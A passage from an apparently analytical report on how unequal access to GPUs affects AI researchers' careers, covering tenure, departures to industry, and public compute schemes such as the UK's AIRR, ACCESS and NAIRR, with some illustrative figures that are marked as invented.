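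Hardware also ages quickly, and a tenure decision may be six years away. The H100 trains Pythia-1B more than twice as fast as its predecessor, the A100, so a professor who buys everything in the first year may be working on slow machines in the years before the decision. Candidates with several offers can bargain for larger startup packages, and an offer from a company probably helps. Universities rarely publish these packages, so there is little data on how much compute they include or whether it affects later promotion.

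### Tenure and grants

Universities weigh publications, teaching, outside experts' letters and grants when they decide on tenure. Allen and Taufer argue that grants partly measure the university the professor works for. A well-resourced university has staff who help write proposals, and it can free professors from teaching while they apply and promise to share a project's costs, which some funders require. This support contributes to the cycle of grants and infrastructure that Allen and Taufer describe. Professors at universities with fewer resources have to spend more of their own time to compete for the same grants.

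Compute is part of that infrastructure. A group with GPUs can run a pilot experiment before it applies for a grant, and reviewers are likely to find a tested idea more convincing. Allen and Taufer also point out that leading a large computing project often requires facilities that universities in EPSCoR states are still building, so researchers there may find it easier to join such projects than to lead them. A promotion committee may give less credit for joining a project than for leading one.

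Short deadlines make existing teams more valuable. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for AI in science, with a first deadline about six weeks later. The NSF has had a programme for early-career researchers at universities that do less research, but its latest call for proposals is inactive.

When the success rate falls, everyone has to write more proposals for the same chance of a grant. If each proposal had a 26% chance and the results were independent, five proposals would give a professor a 78% chance of at least one grant. At the newer rate of 19%, five proposals would give a 65% chance, and it would take seven to reach about 77%. Two more proposals are a bigger burden for someone with a full teaching load and no help with the paperwork.

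Allen and Taufer want others to test this account. Their figures on spending and success rates support parts of it, but they have no data on tenure decisions. A useful test would compare tenure decisions for professors with similar papers but different grants. The cycle may also affect promotion less than it affects universities, because a department where few people win grants may expect fewer from its junior professors. Allen and Taufer also worry that professors who need grants for promotion may study what funders will pay for instead of what they think is most important.

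### How small advantages add up

An advantage that looks modest at each stage can become large over a career. In an invented example, 1,000 students have good access to GPUs and 1,000 have poor access, and good access multiplies the chance of success by 1.3 at each of three stages.

| | Poor access | Good access |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to strong PhD programmes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Get a place (10% or 13%) | 100 | 130 |
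| Get a faculty job (15% or 19.5%) | 15 | 25 |
| Get tenure (60% or 78%) | 9 | 20 |

The group with good access ends up with about 2.2 times as many tenured professors, because it has a 30% advantage at each of three stages (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2). A researcher who studied only one stage would find a 30% gap.

The advantages multiply only if compute gives a new advantage at each stage. If all three committees judged the same paper by the same standard, everyone who passed the first stage would pass the others, and the total advantage would stay at 1.3. It would also stay at 1.3 if students with poor access got the same GPUs as everyone else once they started the PhD. If the PhD committees removed the advantage at their stage by taking into account the hardware each applicant had available, the other two advantages would compound to 1.7.

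The students with poor access who got through the first stage may be unusually good, like the low-compute papers that reviewers accept, so they might do better at later stages than the table assumes. But the advantage of better access could grow from stage to stage if each success brings more hardware.

The best evidence that early success has lasting career benefits comes from Miserocchi and colleagues' study. Among students and postdocs, the effect of an ICLR acceptance on working at a large company grew from 1.8 points in the year of the conference to 9.4 points three years later. Timing probably explains part of this growth, because a student whose paper is accepted in the second year of a PhD may not look for a job until the fifth.

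### Who leaves for companies

According to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 61.7% of 2024–25 computing PhD graduates from US universities whose jobs were known went to companies, and 32.2% went to academic jobs. Departments did not know what 578 of the 2,093 graduates were doing, so the true company share could be anywhere from 45% to 72%. At the departments that reported every year, the company share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4%.

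*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate by Ahmed and colleagues that about 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to industry. The long-term shift toward industry is clearer than the recent trend. Miserocchi and colleagues studied PhD graduates who had published at computer science conferences. Three years after finishing, 26% of the 2005 graduates were on the tenure track and 5% worked at one of six large companies. For the 2020 graduates, the figures were 15% and 11%.

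Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded start-ups. Metz (2019), reporting on an earlier version of the study, put the number of moves to industry at 26 from 2004 to 2009 and 41 in 2018 alone.

Gofman and Jin found that when more tenured AI professors had left a university, its later graduates founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect came mainly from professors who left before the students enrolled, which suggests that the students missed out on teaching. The departures did not seem to deter strong PhD applicants, judging by where winners of prestigious fellowships enrolled.

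*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. Companies employed 48% of them in 2001 and 68% in 2019, and the share of academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years. Three years after moving, those who left published about 64% fewer papers a year than researchers who had moved between universities. A researcher who wants to return to a university may therefore have a weaker recent publication record than one who stayed.

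### Pay or compute

Gofman and Jin say professors leave for reasons including pay, computing resources, data and the chance to see their ideas used in products, but they do not measure how much each one matters. Two studies from 2026 measure much more, but neither separates the effect of pay from that of compute.

Akcigit and colleagues have the best evidence on pay. In 2021, AI researchers at the 99th percentile of pay earned $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. In 2001, the figures were $595,000 and $301,000. Researchers who left for a company eventually earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed universities. Among scientists in all fields, the difference was 23%.

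They also describe the large employers as rich in compute, but they did not measure anyone's access to GPUs. They found that the yearly rate at which academics under 40 left for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The rate for other employers stayed at 2.6%. Academics may have moved for either compute or pay, since large companies had the hardware to train transformers and could also pay more.

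Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who moved to one of the six companies published less than those who moved to the tenure track, but their likelihood of writing an AI paper among the most cited 10% rose relative to that group. Company compute could explain this, but so could better-known colleagues or company rules that allow only the strongest work to be published.

In a CSET survey of 254 people with recent AI PhDs from top US universities, between 64% and 70% rated each of four things as extremely important in a job: room to grow, professional culture, technical challenges and control over their research. International graduates considered salary more often than US citizens did. The answers do not show whether an interest in technical challenges includes wanting to work on the largest models. Three-quarters would consider an academic job and 68% a job at a large company,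 so many were open to both, and a difference in pay or GPUs could have affected which they chose.

A better test would ask researchers to choose between hypothetical jobs that vary in both salary and GPUs. The answer matters to universities because the gaps in pay and computing power cost different amounts to close. Renting eight H100s for a year costs about $192,000 at October's transaction price, and in that time they could train Pythia-1B about 90 times. The rent is far less than the pay gap at the top, so a university could keep some researchers more cheaply with hardware than with salaries, if compute is what they want. It could not match a company that offers thousands of GPUs.

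### When AI agents do more of the research

OpenAI is now hiring people to automate its own research. Its job listing *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* (recursive self-improvement) includes building agents that run experiments and designing tests of a model's research judgement. The company looks for experience in areas such as training language models, evaluating them, building agents or running large distributed systems, and does not mention papers. Students can learn to build agents and evaluations without a large cluster, though they still need a budget for tokens.

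Companies have not stopped hiring junior researchers. In March 2026, OpenAI advertised places in an early-career cohort with base pay of $295,000 (*Research Scientist / Research Engineer*). The advertisement does not give the number of places, and it cannot show whether OpenAI would have hired more people without AI agents.

Jamil (2026), in *Paper-Rich, Trainee-Poor*, argues that AI could let professors keep publishing at the same rate with fewer students, and could strengthen teams that already have plenty of money. This prediction still needs testing, and it concerns research on computing education, where the loss of federal funding is the more immediate threat. If it also holds for AI research, a department could publish as much as before while fewer people got the training they need to start a career. The recent fall in new computer science PhD students fits this prediction, but tighter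 funding could explain it just as easily.

Agents could also make hardware matter more. If an agent saved 30 days of programming in a 123-day project (an invented figure), a group with four A100s could train Pythia-1B one more time in those days, while a group with eight H100s could train it seven more times. The agent writes code equally fast for both groups, but the first would spend most of the saved time waiting for its GPUs.

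## What shared and public compute does for researchers without GPUs

A group that spends much of its time waiting for its own GPUs can apply for time on a publicly funded machine. The time is free and is granted in fixed amounts called allocations. The application rules matter as much as the size of the machine, since a student who isn't allowed to apply, or who gets an answer after the deadline, gains nothing from it.

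### Applying for time on a British supercomputer

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers time on two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, according to the government's *AI Research Resource*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, and a government department run the applications. Newcomers apply through a route called Gateway, which has no closing date.

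Under the Gateway rules in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a project's leader must have a contract with a UK organisation, such as a university, company or charity, and the contract must outlast the project. Many British PhD students live on a stipend and have no employment contract, so a supervisor may have to lead the application. Everyone on the team needs an official work email address, which excludes people working alone.

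Applicants explain what is new about their use of AI, what the project will produce and how it supports government priorities. A staff member lightly reviews the answers, without outside experts, and the team sorts applications into three tiers. Every two weeks, the team allocates the available hours, starting with the top tier. If there are too few hours for that tier, it chooses partly by lottery and favours people who have not used AIRR before. The middle tier may get any remaining hours, also partly by lottery. Successful applicants should have access about a month after applying.

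Each project gets up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, the equivalent of running nearly five GPUs continuously. Renting that much time would cost about $27,400 at October's transaction price for an H100. Isambard-AI's chips are from the same generation as the H100, so by the benchmark used earlier, the award would cover 13 runs of Pythia-1B. A group with four A100s would finish five runs in the same three months. A project that has used over 90% of its hours can ask once for another 5,000.

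Larger awards come through calls with closing dates. The table also lists the rules of two calls that closed in 2026. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes one, the Innovator route, and the government's *AI open access call* describes the other.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Academic leaders | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Anyone with a long enough contract | Staff |
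| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | Lecturers or above | Other applicants |
| AI open access | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Lecturers or above | Other applicants |

In the two larger routes, each applicant reviews about five rival proposals, and UKRI automatically rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the reviewing deadline. It assigns proposals so that the scores applicants give cannot affect the ranking of their own proposals, which removes the incentive to mark rivals down. The scores sort proposals into tiers, and a partial lottery again decides some close cases.

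The open access call offered 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year of non-stop running. That is enough for 160 projects at the minimum request or five at the maximum. The largest award would be about six times the roughly 235,000 GPU-hours that EngGPT2 took, but less than a quarter of what Apertus took. Academics in Britain can therefore now pre-train a medium-sized language model on public hardware, which very few could do on their own machines.

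A six-run study of Pythia-1B with the eightfold overhead of *Latent Introspection* would need about 37,000 GPU-hours on these chips, more than twice what Gateway offers even with the extra 5,000. The next larger award would cover it, but only a lecturer can lead the application, and only when a call is open. A postdoc with their own idea for a study that size therefore needs a more senior colleague to lead the application.

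Past use of computing also affects who gets access. Innovator applicants should already have used a smaller award, or treat their first month as a trial. The open access call scored applicants partly on their previous use of GPUs and on showing that their research could not progress without more. This helps keep code that does not work off an expensive machine, but it also favours groups that already had hardware. Gateway is supposed to let everyone else build up a record of use.

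None of these routes is fast enough for an experiment that a reviewer requests, because ICLR gives authors two weeks to respond and access takes a month. Authors can plan ahead, since Gateway lets them request a start date up to a month after applying. Someone who submitted to ICLR in late September could have applied in early October and had GPUs when the reviews arrived, but they might have lost the lottery, or the reviewers might not have asked for more experiments.

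### ACCESS and NAIRR

The United States has two national schemes, both backed by the NSF. ACCESS, the general one, is open to all sciences. Allen and Taufer describe tiered allocations, from small requests that suit a first project and get quick approval to large ones that go through competitive review. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, and its NSF award ends in 2027.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers access to computing, data and models from public bodies and companies. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. MeriTalk reports the NSF's count as more than 800 research projects. The two figures probably differ because the first includes educators.

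In September 2026 the NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner, according to the San Diego centre's announcement (Bruch, 2026). The money is for running and coordinating the resource. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call for bids, states that it does not cover research or new hardware, so the GPUs have to come from somewhere else. At $250,000 for a machine with eight H100s, $35 million would buy about 1,120 GPUs, almost exactly as many as Harvard's present cluster has.

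The best usage figures cover the national systems from 2014 to 2023, before NAIRR existed. Researchers at R1 universities made up about 71% of users and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time, so the average R1 user took only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere. The imbalance between R1 universities and other institutions therefore comes mostly from who applies and gets in.

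Some imbalance is expected, because R1 universities also employ a large share of computational researchers. Judging whether ACCESS favours them would require knowing how many researchers at each kind of institution could have used it. Allen and Taufer ask whether researchers at less wealthy institutions even know how to use the national systems.

### What the British evaluation found

In November 2026 the British government published a first evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. This baseline study covers the set-up and first period of operation, to give later studies something to compare with. Salmon reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 universities. Britain has well over a hundred universities, so most had no projects.

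London Economics surveyed AIRR's users, and the vast majority said the benefits outweighed the time and resources it took to get access. About two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services. Both results come from people who received something valuable for free. The survey left out researchers whose applications failed or who never applied. Users also can't know what they would have produced without AIRR. Some would have found GPUs elsewhere, and a few might have written a better paper on a topic that needed less computing power.

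During the period that London Economics studied, AIRR had enough capacity for everyone who wanted it, but it was beginning to show signs of strain as the government gave more time to start-ups. Changes to UKRI's rules are another sign of strain. In November 2025, its guidance for Gateway mentioned no lottery, and staff checked only whether a project was in scope, would benefit from AIRR and raised no compliance concerns. UKRI introduced the lottery and the two-weekly ration later. Access is still faster than under the older guidance, which allowed up to two months.

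The government also commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to study future demand. Its survey found that national facilities provide just under a third of the compute academics use, though Technopolis cautions that the survey probably over-represented current users of those facilities. Technopolis's estimate of current total demand is hard to believe. Salmon reports it as 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, which would keep about four million H100s running constantly, or around a quarter of the world's AI compute.

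Estimates of economic returns are much larger than anything measured for individual researchers. A report published with the AIRR evaluation estimates that Britain's public AI compute returns £6 for every £1 spent. London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026) estimates £8.30 for an older machine that serves all the sciences. Both figures are totals for the whole economy, and they could be this high even if all the returns came from groups that already had plenty of hardware.

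### When universities got their first computers

To test whether compute itself raises research output, researchers need to compare places that received it at different times for reasons unrelated to how good their research was. The arrival of the first digital computers at American universities comes fairly close to this. Aldighieri and Malpassi's *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* links publication records to 2,200 computer installations at 184 research universities between 1950 and 1970.

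A UNIVAC I computer cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in 2025 dollars, which is comparable to the $25 million Harvard may spend on its next cluster. Getting one could depend on a gift or a government partnership. New York University got a UNIVAC I in 1952, and the University of Chicago got one in 1958. Researchers whose university had no computer could hardly use one elsewhere. Several universities had access to a computer in Los Angeles by telephone or post, but outside institutions got less than an hour a day to send data, and their staff had to travel there to fix their programs.

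The people who took up computers were already more successful, receiving 4.3 times as many citations as non-users even after Aldighieri and Malpassi allowed for other differences. Simply comparing the two groups would therefore mislead, so the economists used a *triple difference*, which subtracts growth from other causes in stages. The numbers below are invented and show changes in papers per year over a decade.

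| | Subjects that rely on calculation | Other subjects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with a computer | +50 | +25 | 25 |
| University still waiting for one | +20 | +10 | 10 |

If the first university grew because it was rich, all its subjects should have benefited, so only the extra 25 papers in calculation-heavy subjects could come from the computer. At the university without a computer, calculation-heavy subjects also grew by 10 more papers than other subjects, and subtracting these leaves an effect of 15. Aldighieri and Malpassi classified subjects as calculation-heavy by how many papers in each one mentioned manual or mechanical calculation in 1940–1944, before any university could have chosen its subjects with a computer in mind.

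Ten years after a university got a computer, its calculation-heavy physical sciences were publishing about 15% more than its other physical sciences, relative to the same gap at universities that did not yet have one. In the social sciences the figure was 10%. The corresponding increases in citations per paper were about 22% in the physical sciences and 32% in the social sciences. Before the computers arrived, citation rates in calculation-heavy and other subjects had been indistinguishable.

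A second calculation compared whole universities, one subject at a time. Publications rose by about 31% in subjects ranked near the top for reliance on calculation and by 17% in those near the bottom. Computers may have caused part of the 17% rise, since they can help almost anyone, but part may be growth that would have happened anyway, since universities tended to get computers while they were growing. The triple difference removes such growth, so it is better evidence that computers caused the gain.

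Aldighieri and Malpassi attribute the speed of the gains to ideas that people already had but lacked the computers to pursue. Weather forecasters, for instance, had known for decades what to calculate but could not do it. Something similar may be true today of AI researchers without GPUs who already have a larger experiment in mind, such as the many in Gelles and colleagues' survey who had revised a project for lack of compute. It is less likely to be true of people who long ago settled on topics that need little compute.

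But the two cases differ considerably. A 1950s physicist went from no computer to one, while today's student goes from four GPUs to a few more, which probably makes less difference. A university kept its computer for years, but a Gateway award runs out after three months. The study also measures papers and citations by subject and university, not who got a job. If anything, the profile of the early adopters suggests that people who were already doing well were the first in each university to use the new machine.

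### Free hours and nobody to use them

Gelles and colleagues object that if most groups lack skilled people, subsidised GPU time goes to the groups that have them and widens the gap. Public schemes add to the problem because they usually give computing time but no money. UKRI states in its calls that no funding is available, so a professor who wins 10,000 GPU-hours still has to pay someone to run the experiments. At the invented cost used earlier, $100,000 a year for a PhD student, three months of the student's time costs $25,000, nearly as much as renting the GPUs would.

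Public compute programmes can supply training and support staff along with GPU-hours. NAIRR's new centre will offer both, according to GovExec (2026). If a specialist spent an afternoon finding the best settings for a newcomer and achieved the 4.3-fold average speed-up in Khandelwal and colleagues' benchmark, 10,000 GPU-hours could do the work of 43,000 without extra hardware.

Support staff cannot replace a missing student, however, or tell a group which question is worth asking. They are probably most useful to people who already have a project and some programming skill but have never used a large machine. Gateway favours first-time users, which should direct computing hours to these people, but it treats a newcomer at a small college the same as one at Cambridge who has never needed AIRR before.

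### Company donations and pooled clusters

More than 25 companies and non-profit organisations took part in the NAIRR pilot, according to the NSF, among them NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. Companies have long made gifts of this kind. Computer manufacturers donated machines to Georgia Tech, Notre Dame and several other universities in the period Aldighieri and Malpassi studied. The two economists thank NAIRR for computing from the chip companies SambaNova and Groq, so the donation reached economic historians, who would seldom have GPUs of their own.

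Donors decide what compute to give and for how long, and a company can withdraw its GPUs if it needs them for customers. A student planning a five-year PhD would therefore be unwise to rely on donated compute beyond the current project. Researchers may have to rewrite their code to run on unusual chips. Donated compute can also need public money to be usable. In 2024, for example, the NSF paid the San Diego centre to provide technical support to NAIRR groups on NVIDIA's cloud service (Bruch, 2024, *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*).

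Universities can also pool their machines. The National Research Platform, which the University of California San Diego leads with partners in Nebraska and Massachusetts, joins machines at many sites into one shared system. NJEdge (2026) describes how the platform handles system management, cybersecurity and user support for institutions outside the R1 group. A small college can therefore own a GPU server without employing staff with the skills to run it.

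Pooling also shortens queues. In the simple model given earlier, when a single machine is busy 80% of the time, users wait an average of four days to start a one-day job. Suppose ten colleges with such machines combine them into one that is ten times as fast, and jobs split perfectly across it. Each job then takes a tenth of a day, and the average wait falls from four days to under ten hours without any new hardware. The gain is smaller for real jobs, which do not split perfectly, and smallest just before a conference deadline, when all ten colleges want the machine in the same week. Pooling helps most when its members need the machine at different times, for example when chemists and historians share it with AI researchers.

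### Later papers and jobs

Nobody appears to have studied whether applicants who received compute from AIRR, ACCESS or NAIRR later published more or got better jobs than those who were turned down. It would be hard to tell from a simple comparison how much the compute helped, because reviewers pick the stronger proposals.

The British lotteries offer a way round this. Chance decides some awards within a tier, so winners and losers should be equally good on average, and any later difference between them would come from the GPU time. Analysts would have to compare first-time users only with each other, since Gateway favours them. They would also have to allow for losers who win a later award or find GPUs elsewhere, which would make the award look less useful than it was.

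Such a study could detect a large effect on papers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of applicants who lost the lottery and 40% of those who won had a paper at a main conference within two years. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. That is feasible if UKRI keeps the lottery for several years and records its results.

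Effects on jobs are much harder to detect. On Miserocchi and colleagues' figures, the same ten-point rise would add only about 0.6 percentage points to a student's roughly 4% chance of joining a large technology company. Researchers would need nearly 20,000 people in each group to detect a change that small, but British universities ran 414 AIRR projects in the period London Economics studied.
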